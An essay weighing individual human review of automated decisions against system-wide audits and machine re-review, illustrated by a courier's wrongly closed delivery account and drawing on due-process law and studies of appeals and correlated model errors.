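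This argument has two problems. First, a company could make a senior manager responsible for the fraud system as a whole, without reviewing a single closure. Defenders can reply that a manager who answers for a thousand closures a week has not explained Nadia's to her. Second, a junior reviewer who has no say over the system can't answer for much either, and may be there mainly to take the blame for it.

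Abiri raises the other difficulty, which concerns private companies. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on which posts the company should allow. Such a body can make the company's decisions less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Likewise, a fair review would give Nadia a better answer about her account but would not give couriers a say in what counts as fraud.

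### How much review a decision deserves

Few defenders of the right want a full hearing for every refused store card. American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped paying him. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required such a hearing for people on welfare. It did not require one for Eldridge, partly because disability cases turned largely on medical reports that an official could assess on paper, and because he could have a hearing afterwards. The test weighs

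- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far the added procedure would reduce it;
- the public interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the added procedure.

The test binds only government bodies in the United States, so it would not help Nadia in court. It is still a useful way to ask what a platform should offer her. Citron cites Judge Richard Posner's reading of the test, on which it minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure itself. The Court uses no formula, but one can write the comparison like this. Let p be the probability that a challenged closure is wrong, d the share of wrong closures that a review would correct, and L the courier's loss from a wrong closure. A review may also reopen accounts that the platform was right to close, so let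 f be the share of rightful closures it reverses and H the harm from each. If a review costs c, it is worth holding when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × H > c

Suppose a courier who loses her account goes without £300 a week for ten weeks, so L is £3,000. One challenged closure in five is wrong, and a careful reviewer corrects half of those. The reviewer also reinstates 5% of the couriers who did cheat, each of whom costs the platform £1,000. The expected benefit of a review is then £300 minus £40, or £260, well above the £30 cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. These figures are invented, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

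A token review fails the same test. If the reviewer corrects only one wrong closure in fifty, the benefit falls to £12 and the platform has wasted £18. Even the most careful review of a refused store card would fail if the refusal cost the applicant only £20 in inconvenience.

The test also applies to the form of the review. Nadia's dispute, like Eldridge's, is largely about records. A reviewer who obtained the location data and let her comment on it in writing might judge the case as well as one who met her, at a much lower cost. A meeting would add more if the platform thought she was lying about the phone.

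However, the test does not settle who should conduct the review. The legal scholar Kent Barnett notes that the Supreme Court has never applied *Mathews* to the separate requirement of an impartial adjudicator. Someone who wanted software to hear Nadia's challenge could accept the calculation and use a lower value for c. Another legal scholar, Jerry Mashaw, objected in 1976 that the test concentrates on accuracy and leaves out the dignity of the person before the agency. If being heard has value in itself, the formula above omits that value.

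### Citron's technological due process

Citron objects that *Mathews* is a poor way to count costs and benefits when software makes the decisions. In the cases the Court had in mind, an extra hearing cost about the same every time. If schools had to hold a full hearing before suspending one pupil, they would have to pay for one before every later suspension. With software, an expert may charge a great deal to trace a fault, but once a programmer has fixed it, every later decision benefits at almost no cost.

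Suppose an expert would charge £20,000 to establish that Nadia's app logs deliveries late wherever there is no signal. That is far more than the £3,000 she lost, but far less than the £600,000 a year the fault would cost couriers if it wrongly closed 200 accounts a year. Citron would have courts count the benefit to all future cases, with later benefits discounted to their present value. Those benefits depend on someone correcting the software, because reopening Nadia's account would not help the other couriers.

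Citron also doubts that an ordinary hearing is impartial when a computer made the first decision. A hearing officer with no connection to either party may still believe that computers rarely err, which is a form of automation bias. Citron proposes training officers about this bias and requiring them to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer's findings. The system should also keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so that officers can check its decision.

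These measures suit the systems of 2008, in which programmers wrote out the rules. A model that learns from examples may have no list of rules to record. Landau and colleagues ask instead that an agency keep each version of a system, with its settings, so that the agency can reproduce a contested decision from the same inputs. Nadia's reviewer could then enter the correct delivery times and see whether the account would have stayed open.

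A hearing officer who trusts the rules as programmed cannot correct some faults. Citron describes a benefits system in Colorado that imposed income and asset limits on breast-cancer patients, contrary to the law. A reviewer who reapplied those limits would have refused the patients again. Many of Citron's remedies therefore concern the system instead of the hearing. Citron recommends that agencies publish the source code, run test cases designed by independent experts and invite public comment before the system goes live.

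Citron would also leave some decisions entirely to humans, such as those in which the law allows people to plead extenuating circumstances. One objection is that officials with discretion can be prejudiced, and prejudice tends to hurt the same group repeatedly. Citron concedes the danger and suggests that software could require officials to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. On this view, a human would decide Nadia's case, since an innocent explanation is an extenuating circumstance that nobody programmed the software to consider.

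### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They observe that American proposals focus on assessing systems in advance, and they want to add an individual right to such measures. In their view, this right would continue a long American tradition of due process.

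They classify procedures for contesting decisions in two ways. A law can set detailed rules, with fixed steps and deadlines, or a broad standard that leaves organisations to work out the details. It can also cover only procedure or give people a substantive right, meaning an entitlement to a particular result if the facts support their case. Together, these distinctions produce four types, which they illustrate with existing laws.

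| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | US copyright takedowns | US credit-card billing disputes |
| **Broad standard** | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under American copyright rules, a website removes a video when someone claims to own it. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and the site restores the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. The website never has to decide who is right. The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to remove results about them. The company must weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information, and it has few fixed steps for doing so.

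American rules on billing disputes come closest to what Nadia needs. They list what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The cardholder has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company must settle the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. Until then, the cardholder need not pay the disputed amount. A company that doesn't follow the procedure forfeits up to $50 of that amount, even if the charge was correct. The GDPR, by contrast, lets Nadia contest the closure but does not specify which grounds should succeed.

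Kaminski and Urban offer the four types as a basis for designing such laws, and the usual legal arguments about rules and standards help decide which type suits which decision. Detailed rules work best for large numbers of similar disputes, especially where one side is much stronger and would otherwise interpret a vague duty in its own favour. Account closures for fraud are an example. A law could entitle couriers to see the recorded times within a week, and to get their accounts back if the times are false. A broad standard is better when the relevant considerations vary greatly between cases, as they do when a hospital decides who should receive a scarce treatment. The drawback of a standard is that someone trustworthy has to apply it, and for most couriers the person applying it works for the platform.

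### Respect, and what people say they want

Defenders of the argument from respect say that closing Nadia's account for fraud amounts to calling her a cheat, and that she is entitled to reply to someone who can understand the accusation and change their mind. In their view, a company that uses software both to accuse her and to handle her reply treats her as an item to be sorted, which would be wrong even if the software were right about her.

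*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, records the idea that human review helps to "uphold human dignity". It also suggests that people may ask for human review because they distrust algorithms. The difference matters because distrust would be a reason to want human reviewers only until people trusted the machines. Experiments can help distinguish these motives, although they cannot establish what organisations owe people.

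In an early study, *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review procedures that differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred human reviewers, but they also wanted to take part in the review and to get a prompt answer. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt summarise the results in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), writing that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about the reviewer's identity.

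A later experiment suggests a more self-interested reason for wanting a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people expect a human to be easier to influence and so more likely to give them what they want. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If people want a human because they expect to influence the decision, their preference may have little to do with respect.

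People's judgements of fairness depend heavily on whether a decision favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an online experiment that varied both the result people received and what they were told about the algorithm. A favourable result raised fairness ratings more than being told that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups lowered them. If a platform asked couriers after their reviews whether the process was fair, their answers would therefore mostly reflect whether they had got their accounts back.

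Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 psychology experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could state their views, even when the decision had already been made and nothing they said could change it. They judged it fairer still if they could speak before the decision. People thus seem to value both being heard and having a chance to affect the result.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment is the most direct recent test. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and what safeguards they offered. Nobody was hired or rejected, so a favourable outcome could not influence the answers. The table shows how much each change affected the chance that a job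 seeker would choose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI has passed, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
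| The employer explains the decision | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

The effect of offering an appeal barely changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them, so the result is consistent with people valuing an appeal partly for its own sake. Applicants may instead have assumed that a company with a poor system would also run poor appeals, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than the stated figures indicated.

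The experiment also offered only appeals to a human, so the 15.6 points combine the value of a second review with the value of having a person conduct it. They do not show how many applicants would have been satisfied with a second machine. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals were free and instant.

Studies that test human involvement separately from the chance to appeal give mixed results. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people an imaginary loan decision. Those who could contest it thought the procedure fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the human in the loan study only supervised, whereas in their own study a human made the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance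 with Humans and Machines*, tested several combinations of human and machine decision-making in imaginary cases of policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated machine predictions with a large human role as fairest and machines deciding alone as least fair. Both experiments concern the original decision more than its review, so they are only indirect evidence about what Nadia should get.

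Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied why the decision-maker matters by interviewing 21 people and then running an experiment with 223, in which an authority used an algorithm to enforce its rules. Who made the decision affected how fair people thought it was, through their beliefs about the decision-maker's ability and integrity. This gives defenders of the right some support, since people evidently don't regard all decision-makers as interchangeable. But beliefs about ability can be mistaken. If people want a human reviewer because they expect one to be competent, evidence that reviewers miss most errors would undercut that preference, though not the moral claim about respect.

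Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued the bias audit least, well below any safeguard they could use themselves. This doesn't show that audits do less good, because each applicant was choosing a system to judge her own application, and an audit mostly protects other people.

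## The case for checking whole systems instead of single decisions

An audit protects people who never challenge a decision. Sceptics of human review think that most people harmed by an AI system never do, and that a few experts who found and fixed its faults would help them more than a large staff answering challenges. Some sceptics also argue that the promise of human review makes bad systems look safe.

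### A well-calibrated decision, whoever makes it

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined the main reasons for wanting a human decision and concluded that none supports a general right to one. Huq was writing about decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare. The argument also applies to human review, because the right in question is to have a person exercise judgement after a machine has classified someone.

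The first argument for checking whole systems is accuracy. American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably rare across all its cases, and they do not promise a correct result in each one, even in criminal cases. By that standard, machines often do better than the people they replace. Huq cites research estimating that the share of released domestic-violence defendants who offend again would fall from 20% to 10% if forecasts replaced judges' decisions. The city of Flint, Michigan, had software that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective, but under pressure from residents it went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Having a person decide where to dig did not help the households whose defective pipes were missed.

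Huq also doubts that taking part in a decision has enough value of its own to support the right to human review. Criminal defendants in America usually exercise their right to counsel by choosing a lawyer to speak for them, so the law there mostly protects the choice of a representative. Defenders of human review can answer that the lawyer still speaks to a person.

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, in place of a right to a human. Statisticians call a forecast calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome happens to about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the tool should not rest on flawed training data and should meet the common standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work. Nadia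 could use such a right to complain that the fraud system's data is bad wherever phones lose their signal.

The reference to industry standards is a weakness. If every delivery app logs deliveries late in tower blocks, Nadia's app meets the standard and she has no complaint. Huq's limits on automation might help her more. Huq says machines should not decide where there is too little data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical element. Whether someone should lose her living over nineteen late deliveries is at least partly an ethical question.

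### What the promise of a human can hide

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green mostly uses "oversight" to mean human involvement in the original decision. Green argues that people are bad at this job, which experiments can test, and that officials assume people are good at it and so adopt systems that nobody should be using.

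Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, the court's worries about errors and bias are as serious as before. An agency that distrusts an algorithm enough to want people to overrule it regularly should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

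The policies also direct blame at the people who use the system. After a false face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to put the system into use. Disciplining the officers did not solve the problem. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2023 another false match led Detroit police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant, and the police chief at the time again blamed poor investigative work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against "scapegoating" people for failures they could not have prevented.

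Green's argument applies only partly to a review that follows a challenge. Unlike the Detroit officers, a reviewer who hears from Nadia has the affected person's side of the story. But the review can still give false comfort, because a platform that can say "every courier may appeal to a person" has a ready answer for anyone who asks why its fraud system makes mistakes. Abolishing the review would not make the platform repair the system, though, so Green's argument is a better reason to impose further duties than to take the review away.

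Green proposes such duties for government agencies. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Green would forbid some uses. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, with at most some human supervision. People alone would decide where discretion matters and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

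An agency that wanted a human to oversee the algorithm would have to prove that the oversight works in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the council has discussed their reports in public and agreed.

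In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain why adding a person to an automated system so often disappoints. Lawmakers tend to list what people do better and what machines do better, then assume that a combination will have the strengths of both. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, because the person slows the machine down but still has no time to think.

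Lawmakers also seldom say what the human reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, among them correcting errors, giving reasons that justify the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and keeping a human employed. These roles can conflict. If the platform expects Nadia's reviewer to explain its decisions to angry couriers, the reviewer has a motive to find the decisions justified and is therefore less likely to find errors.

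Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to first choose the person's role and then regulate the person and the machine together, as lawmakers already do with railways and nuclear reactors. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide. One of them, Kaminski, also co-wrote *The Right to Contest AI*, so accepting their criticism does not mean giving up the right to contest AI decisions.

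### One fault and 10,000 people

The sceptics' simplest argument, made by Green, is that the right to human review puts the burden of challenging a decision on the people it has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to act. They have to learn of the decision, see that it is wrong, know that they can challenge it and find the time to do so.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 500,000 decisions a year with software that misreads one kind of payslip. The fault costs 10,000 people £600 each, or £6 million in total. Half of them realise the sum is wrong, a fifth of those know they can ask for a review, and a fifth of those who know ask for one. The agency therefore receives 200 challenges, from 2% of the people affected.

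| What the agency does | People repaid, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Reviews the challenges, and reviewers catch half the errors | 100 |
| Reviews the challenges, and reviewers catch every error | 200 |
| Repairs the software for future decisions only | 0 |
| Repairs the software and recalculates every affected case | 10,000 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 9,800 of the 10,000 people out of pocket, because reviewers see only the 200 cases that are challenged. Those 200 people are also unlikely to be typical. If the better-off half challenge at a rate of 3.5% and the poorer half at 0.5%, 175 of the 200 challenges come from the better-off half.

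Huq develops this point in the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In the summer of 2020, the pandemic stopped school examinations, and exam bodies estimated grades from data instead. Wealthier families are better placed to appeal. Some would appeal against low grades that were correct, and reviewers would wrongly raise a few of them, while nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Huq concludes that individual appeals could make the results less accurate and less fair than the machine's.

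Suppose the agency's reviewers spend the same effort on 200 decisions picked at random from the 500,000. About four will involve the misread payslip. If the reviewers again notice the error half the time, they have about an 87% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Finding it once is enough if the agency then recalculates everyone's benefit.

This result depends on the fault being common. If it affected only 50 people, a random sample of 200 would have a 2% chance of including any of them, while there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them would challenge the decision. The result also depends on the error being visible in the file. An auditor can find a misread payslip by reading the payslip, but the file would not show Nadia's missing phone signal.

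The comparison also understates the value of challenges. All 200 challengers have the same fault in their files, against about four people in the random sample, so anyone who read the challenges together would find the fault almost at once. An agency that did so and then recalculated every case would repay all 10,000 people. The other 9,800 benefit when the agency reopens their cases, and a challenge can prompt that as well as an audit can. The sceptics are right about an agency that corrects 200 payslips one by one without investigating why the errors recur.

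### What the checks would look like

The best time to find a fault in a system is before it is used, because nobody has yet been harmed. Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for care under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the launch. Pi and colleagues report that fewer people lost their care than early projections had suggested. But testers find the faults they think to look for. A delivery platform that tested its fraud system on its own records would see nothing wrong with the record of Nadia's nineteen late deliveries. To find the fault, it would have to send someone up the tower blocks with a phone.

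Random audits after launch could catch some of what testing misses. Huq favours a compulsory audit or an ombudsman to examine unchallenged decisions and investigate which groups bear the errors. Defenders of individual review object that auditors miss facts peculiar to one person. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions already rely too heavily on what can be counted, and an auditor who works from the same records will miss the same facts. The auditor can address this by phoning some of the people in the sample. If an auditor called twenty couriers whose accounts the platform had closed for delays and several mentioned the lifts or the phone signal, the platform would learn something missing from its data. These calls make an audit slower and more expensive, and they don't help a courier with an unusual excuse whom the auditor doesn't call.

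Someone independent has to do the auditing. According to the Psyche essay, the Michigan unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS, because state law imposes heavy penalties for fraud. An agency that gains revenue from fraud penalties has little reason to look for false accusations. Regulators could do the audits, but Pi and colleagues found that a lack of resources limits what they can achieve, and a British regulator that struggles to answer complaints is poorly placed to audit every lender and delivery app. Lawmakers could make organisations pay for outside auditors, but those auditors would then depend on their clients for work.

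The third measure is to reopen all similar cases after one error comes to light, as Michigan eventually did. The EU's Platform Work Directive does not go that far, since its duty to prevent similar decisions would not by itself reopen accounts already closed. A duty to reopen would be easy to apply to the misread payslips, because the agency could search for them. It would be harder to apply to a model that learned from examples, because reviewers may not be able to tell from one wrong result which others are wrong for the same reason. In Nadia's case, the platform could start with every account closure based on late deliveries logged just after a phone reconnected.

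People can also challenge a system together. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, call for a group right to contest AI systems and for ways to use existing individual rights collectively. A couriers' union that collected 300 closure notices might notice that half the addresses were in tower blocks, a pattern no courier could see from her own case. Groups can also share the cost of lawyers and experts. But group challenges are slow. In 2023, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, for discrimination. The court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action in 2025, and it was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote. They attribute the delay partly to the division of responsibility between Workday and its clients.

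### What has made organisations change their systems

Pi and colleagues studied 43 public disputes over AI, from benefit cuts to chatbots and data centres. They judged that organisations withdrew the system or project in 16 cases and repaired it in five. Of the 16 disputes that ended in withdrawal, seven were over within the year, but four lasted at least five years.

| System | What brought change | Length of dispute | Result |
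|---|---|---|---|
| UK school grades, 2020 | Protests and threats of legal action | Days | Government reinstated teachers' grades for everyone |
| Stanford's allocation of Covid vaccines | Protest by junior doctors | Days | Hospital dropped the algorithm |
| Houston's scoring of teachers | Union lawsuit | 3 years | District agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not challenge |
| Missouri's Medicaid eligibility | Public review and audit before launch | 5 years | State repaired the algorithm |
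| Arkansas's home-care hours | Lawsuits by patients and legal aid groups | 7 years | State replaced the algorithm and paid damages |
| Idaho's Medicaid budgets | Lawsuit by patients | More than 14 years | State agreed to a replacement, still incomplete in 2026 |

Results came quickly where the harm was immediate and one institution was clearly responsible and had an alternative. The British government could abandon its grading algorithm within days because teachers had already assessed the pupils. Publicity helped, but Pi and colleagues found that even a large coalition failed when the organisation had no cheap alternative or no one could force it to act.

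Arkansas's experience supports the sceptics' suspicion of individual remedies. In 2016, the state's algorithm sharply cut home care hours for nearly half of recipients. The state resisted an audit of the whole system while making exceptions for particular patients who sued. An organisation can likewise use individual reviews to settle with the people who complain and avoid looking at anyone else's case.

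Yet individuals started most of the disputes in the table, and their lawsuits exposed faults that officials had missed or defended. In Arkansas, evidence the state had to disclose in court showed that the algorithm gave patients too few hours and did not account for some conditions. A single complaint can be enough to get a fault corrected. After an Air Canada chatbot misled one customer about a fare, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, and the airline corrected the chatbot.

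The lawsuits in Idaho and Houston weaken the case for replacing individual rights with audits. Idaho said that its budget formula was a trade secret, and the Houston school district kept its scoring method from teachers on similar grounds, so outsiders could not examine either system to show what was wrong with it. The patients and teachers instead used their individual right to a fair procedure to challenge the whole system. They argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the results, and both groups won settlements that restricted or replaced the system. However, the settlement in Idaho did not guarantee a prompt replacement. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, and in March 2025 a court held it in contempt for the delay and appointed an official to supervise the work.

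Pi and colleagues drew their cases from press coverage, research and a database of AI incidents, so their collection cannot show whether audits or challenges work better. The press does not report when a platform quietly reinstates one courier or when an agency's testers find a misread payslip before launch.

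## The case for letting machines hear challenges first

A person needs time to review even one courier's request to reopen an account, and a large platform may receive thousands of these requests a day. Some companies therefore want AI to re-examine most challenges and pass only some to people. A machine can answer within seconds, apply the same standard to everyone and read the whole file every time.

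In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) argued for more automation. It plans to use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Those results concern first decisions. Challenges are probably harder, since people have more reason to contest a decision that looks wrong.

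According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. But six months after Meta published that rule, Jasmine Ault's appeal was over within minutes. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting and states that Meta has laid off staff who judged accounts and handled appeals. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review. A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff.

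The volume is large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. For 200 billion items, that would mean fewer than 200 million mistakes. If users challenged 10 million removals a quarter and a person spent ten minutes on each, Meta would need about 3,500 full-time reviewers. A company of Meta's size could hire them, so volume makes human review slow and expensive but not impossible. Human review can also grow. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and more than doubled its review team in recent months, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

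There is better evidence that machines are consistent. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law should apply to an imaginary car accident, an exercise that 61 American federal judges had already done. The experiment varied the location of the accident, the type of legal doctrine and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so significantly less often.

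Whether that is good depends on the case. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT with human judges on a criminal appeal. It found that GPT followed precedent more strictly than the judges, much as law students did, and concluded that GPT was "not ready for prime time". Strictness would not harm Nadia, because the fraud rule clears her once someone corrects the delivery times. It could harm a courier whose times are accurate but who was late because the lifts were broken.

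### Running the same model again

The simplest automated review runs the same model on the case again. In Nadia's case, the platform recalculates her fraud score from the same record, including the nineteen late deliveries. An ordinary scoring model gives the same answer to the same input, so this review can only confirm the closure of her account. A language model may give a different answer on the second run, but then whether an honest courier gets her account back depends on chance.

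Language models are also poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 models on the same errors in their own output and in text from elsewhere. The average "blind spot", roughly the share of errors that they could correct in other text but missed in their own, was 64.5%. These models did not reason at length before answering, so newer ones may do better. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends starting a new session, so that the model treats the earlier answer as someone else's work. That could fix a slip in reasoning, but the new session would still contain Nadia's false delivery times.

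### Using a different model

A platform could instead buy a second model from another company, but the benefit is limited because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

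Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula, in which k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

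effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine model judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more such models could never raise that number above about 2.6. The human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, so their mistakes overlapped much less.

The same correlation reduces the value of a second check. Suppose the fraud system and the second checker each misjudge 10% of couriers. If their errors are independent, the checker repeats one in ten of the system's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance of repeating a mistake is 0.1 + 0.9φ.

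| Correlation between errors (φ) | Wrongly closed accounts reopened, per 1,000 challenged | Rightly closed accounts reopened, per 1,000 challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 720 | 80 |
| 0.39 | 549 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 360 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the checker is 90% accurate across all couriers. A platform that advertises this figure therefore tells Nadia very little, because she needs a checker that is right in cases where the fraud system was wrong.

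Tests of newer models give no reason to expect that models will stop repeating each other's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. When a fast classifier called Jev was most confidently wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, and more expensive language models from the same vendors did no better in that role.

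An appeal system that shares the first system's errors can also fail the same people again. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested nine moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. All nine did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities, so a user whose post one system wrongly removed might well lose the appeal to another.

Human reviewers employed by the platform are not fully independent either. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a platform's second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first.

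### Giving the machine new evidence

A second check can be far more useful if it examines something the first did not. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system, built partly by Amazon staff, for handling sellers' appeals against restrictions on a large online marketplace. A junior reviewer screens the appeals, and a senior reviewer re-examines the ones the first rejects. Senior reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had made an extra check, such as comparing an invoice with supplier records, rather than because they had reasoned better about the same file.

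The software imitates those checks in four steps:

1. It identifies the grounds on which the junior reviewer rejected the appeal.
2. It finds similar past cases and the checks that settled them.
3. It searches the new file for evidence that would complete each check.
4. It recommends reinstatement or rejection, or lists the evidence that is missing.

A language model alone agreed with the senior reviewer in 70.8% of test cases. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to tie its conclusions to checks and could request more information, and to 95.8% with the full system. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so the test was probably tiny.

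The live results, from January 2026 onwards, are more informative. The system agreed with the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases. The published rates imply that it approved 47 of the 48 sellers the reviewer reinstated, and it approved nobody the reviewer kept out. The senior reviewer can be wrong, so high agreement doesn't prove that the system was accurate. Still, these results come from real challenges, unlike those of the legal exercises and most research on machine judges.

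In Nadia's case, such a system might request her phone company's coverage map and the platform's location data. The result would depend on whether the platform gave the software access to that data. In the marketplace, people settled some cases with methods unavailable to the software, including physical checks of warehouse bins.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

The fourth design lets a machine settle some challenges and refer the rest to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a way to estimate when a moderation model is likely to be wrong and to weigh the cost of the error against the cost of a human review. In the earlier example, a review costs £30 and a wrong closure costs a courier £3,000. If the reviewer always corrects the error, the case should go to a person whenever the machine has more than a 1% chance of wrongly upholding the closure. If the reviewer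 corrects only half of such errors, the threshold is 2%.

This works only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Nadia's file looks like a clear case of fraud, so the machine would probably have high confidence and not refer her case to a human. A sensible sorting rule would therefore also refer cases based on how much the person could lose, as Meta's rule on lost accounts does, and whenever someone alleges a fact that the machine cannot check.

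Sorting can also decide which cases reviewers see first. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that moderating tweets with AI alone would either remove many harmless tweets or miss much of the hate speech. It then simulated having people review the tweets that scored highest for predicted hatefulness and early engagement. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. A platform that divided its reviewers equally between languages would therefore serve Arabic speakers much worse than German speakers.

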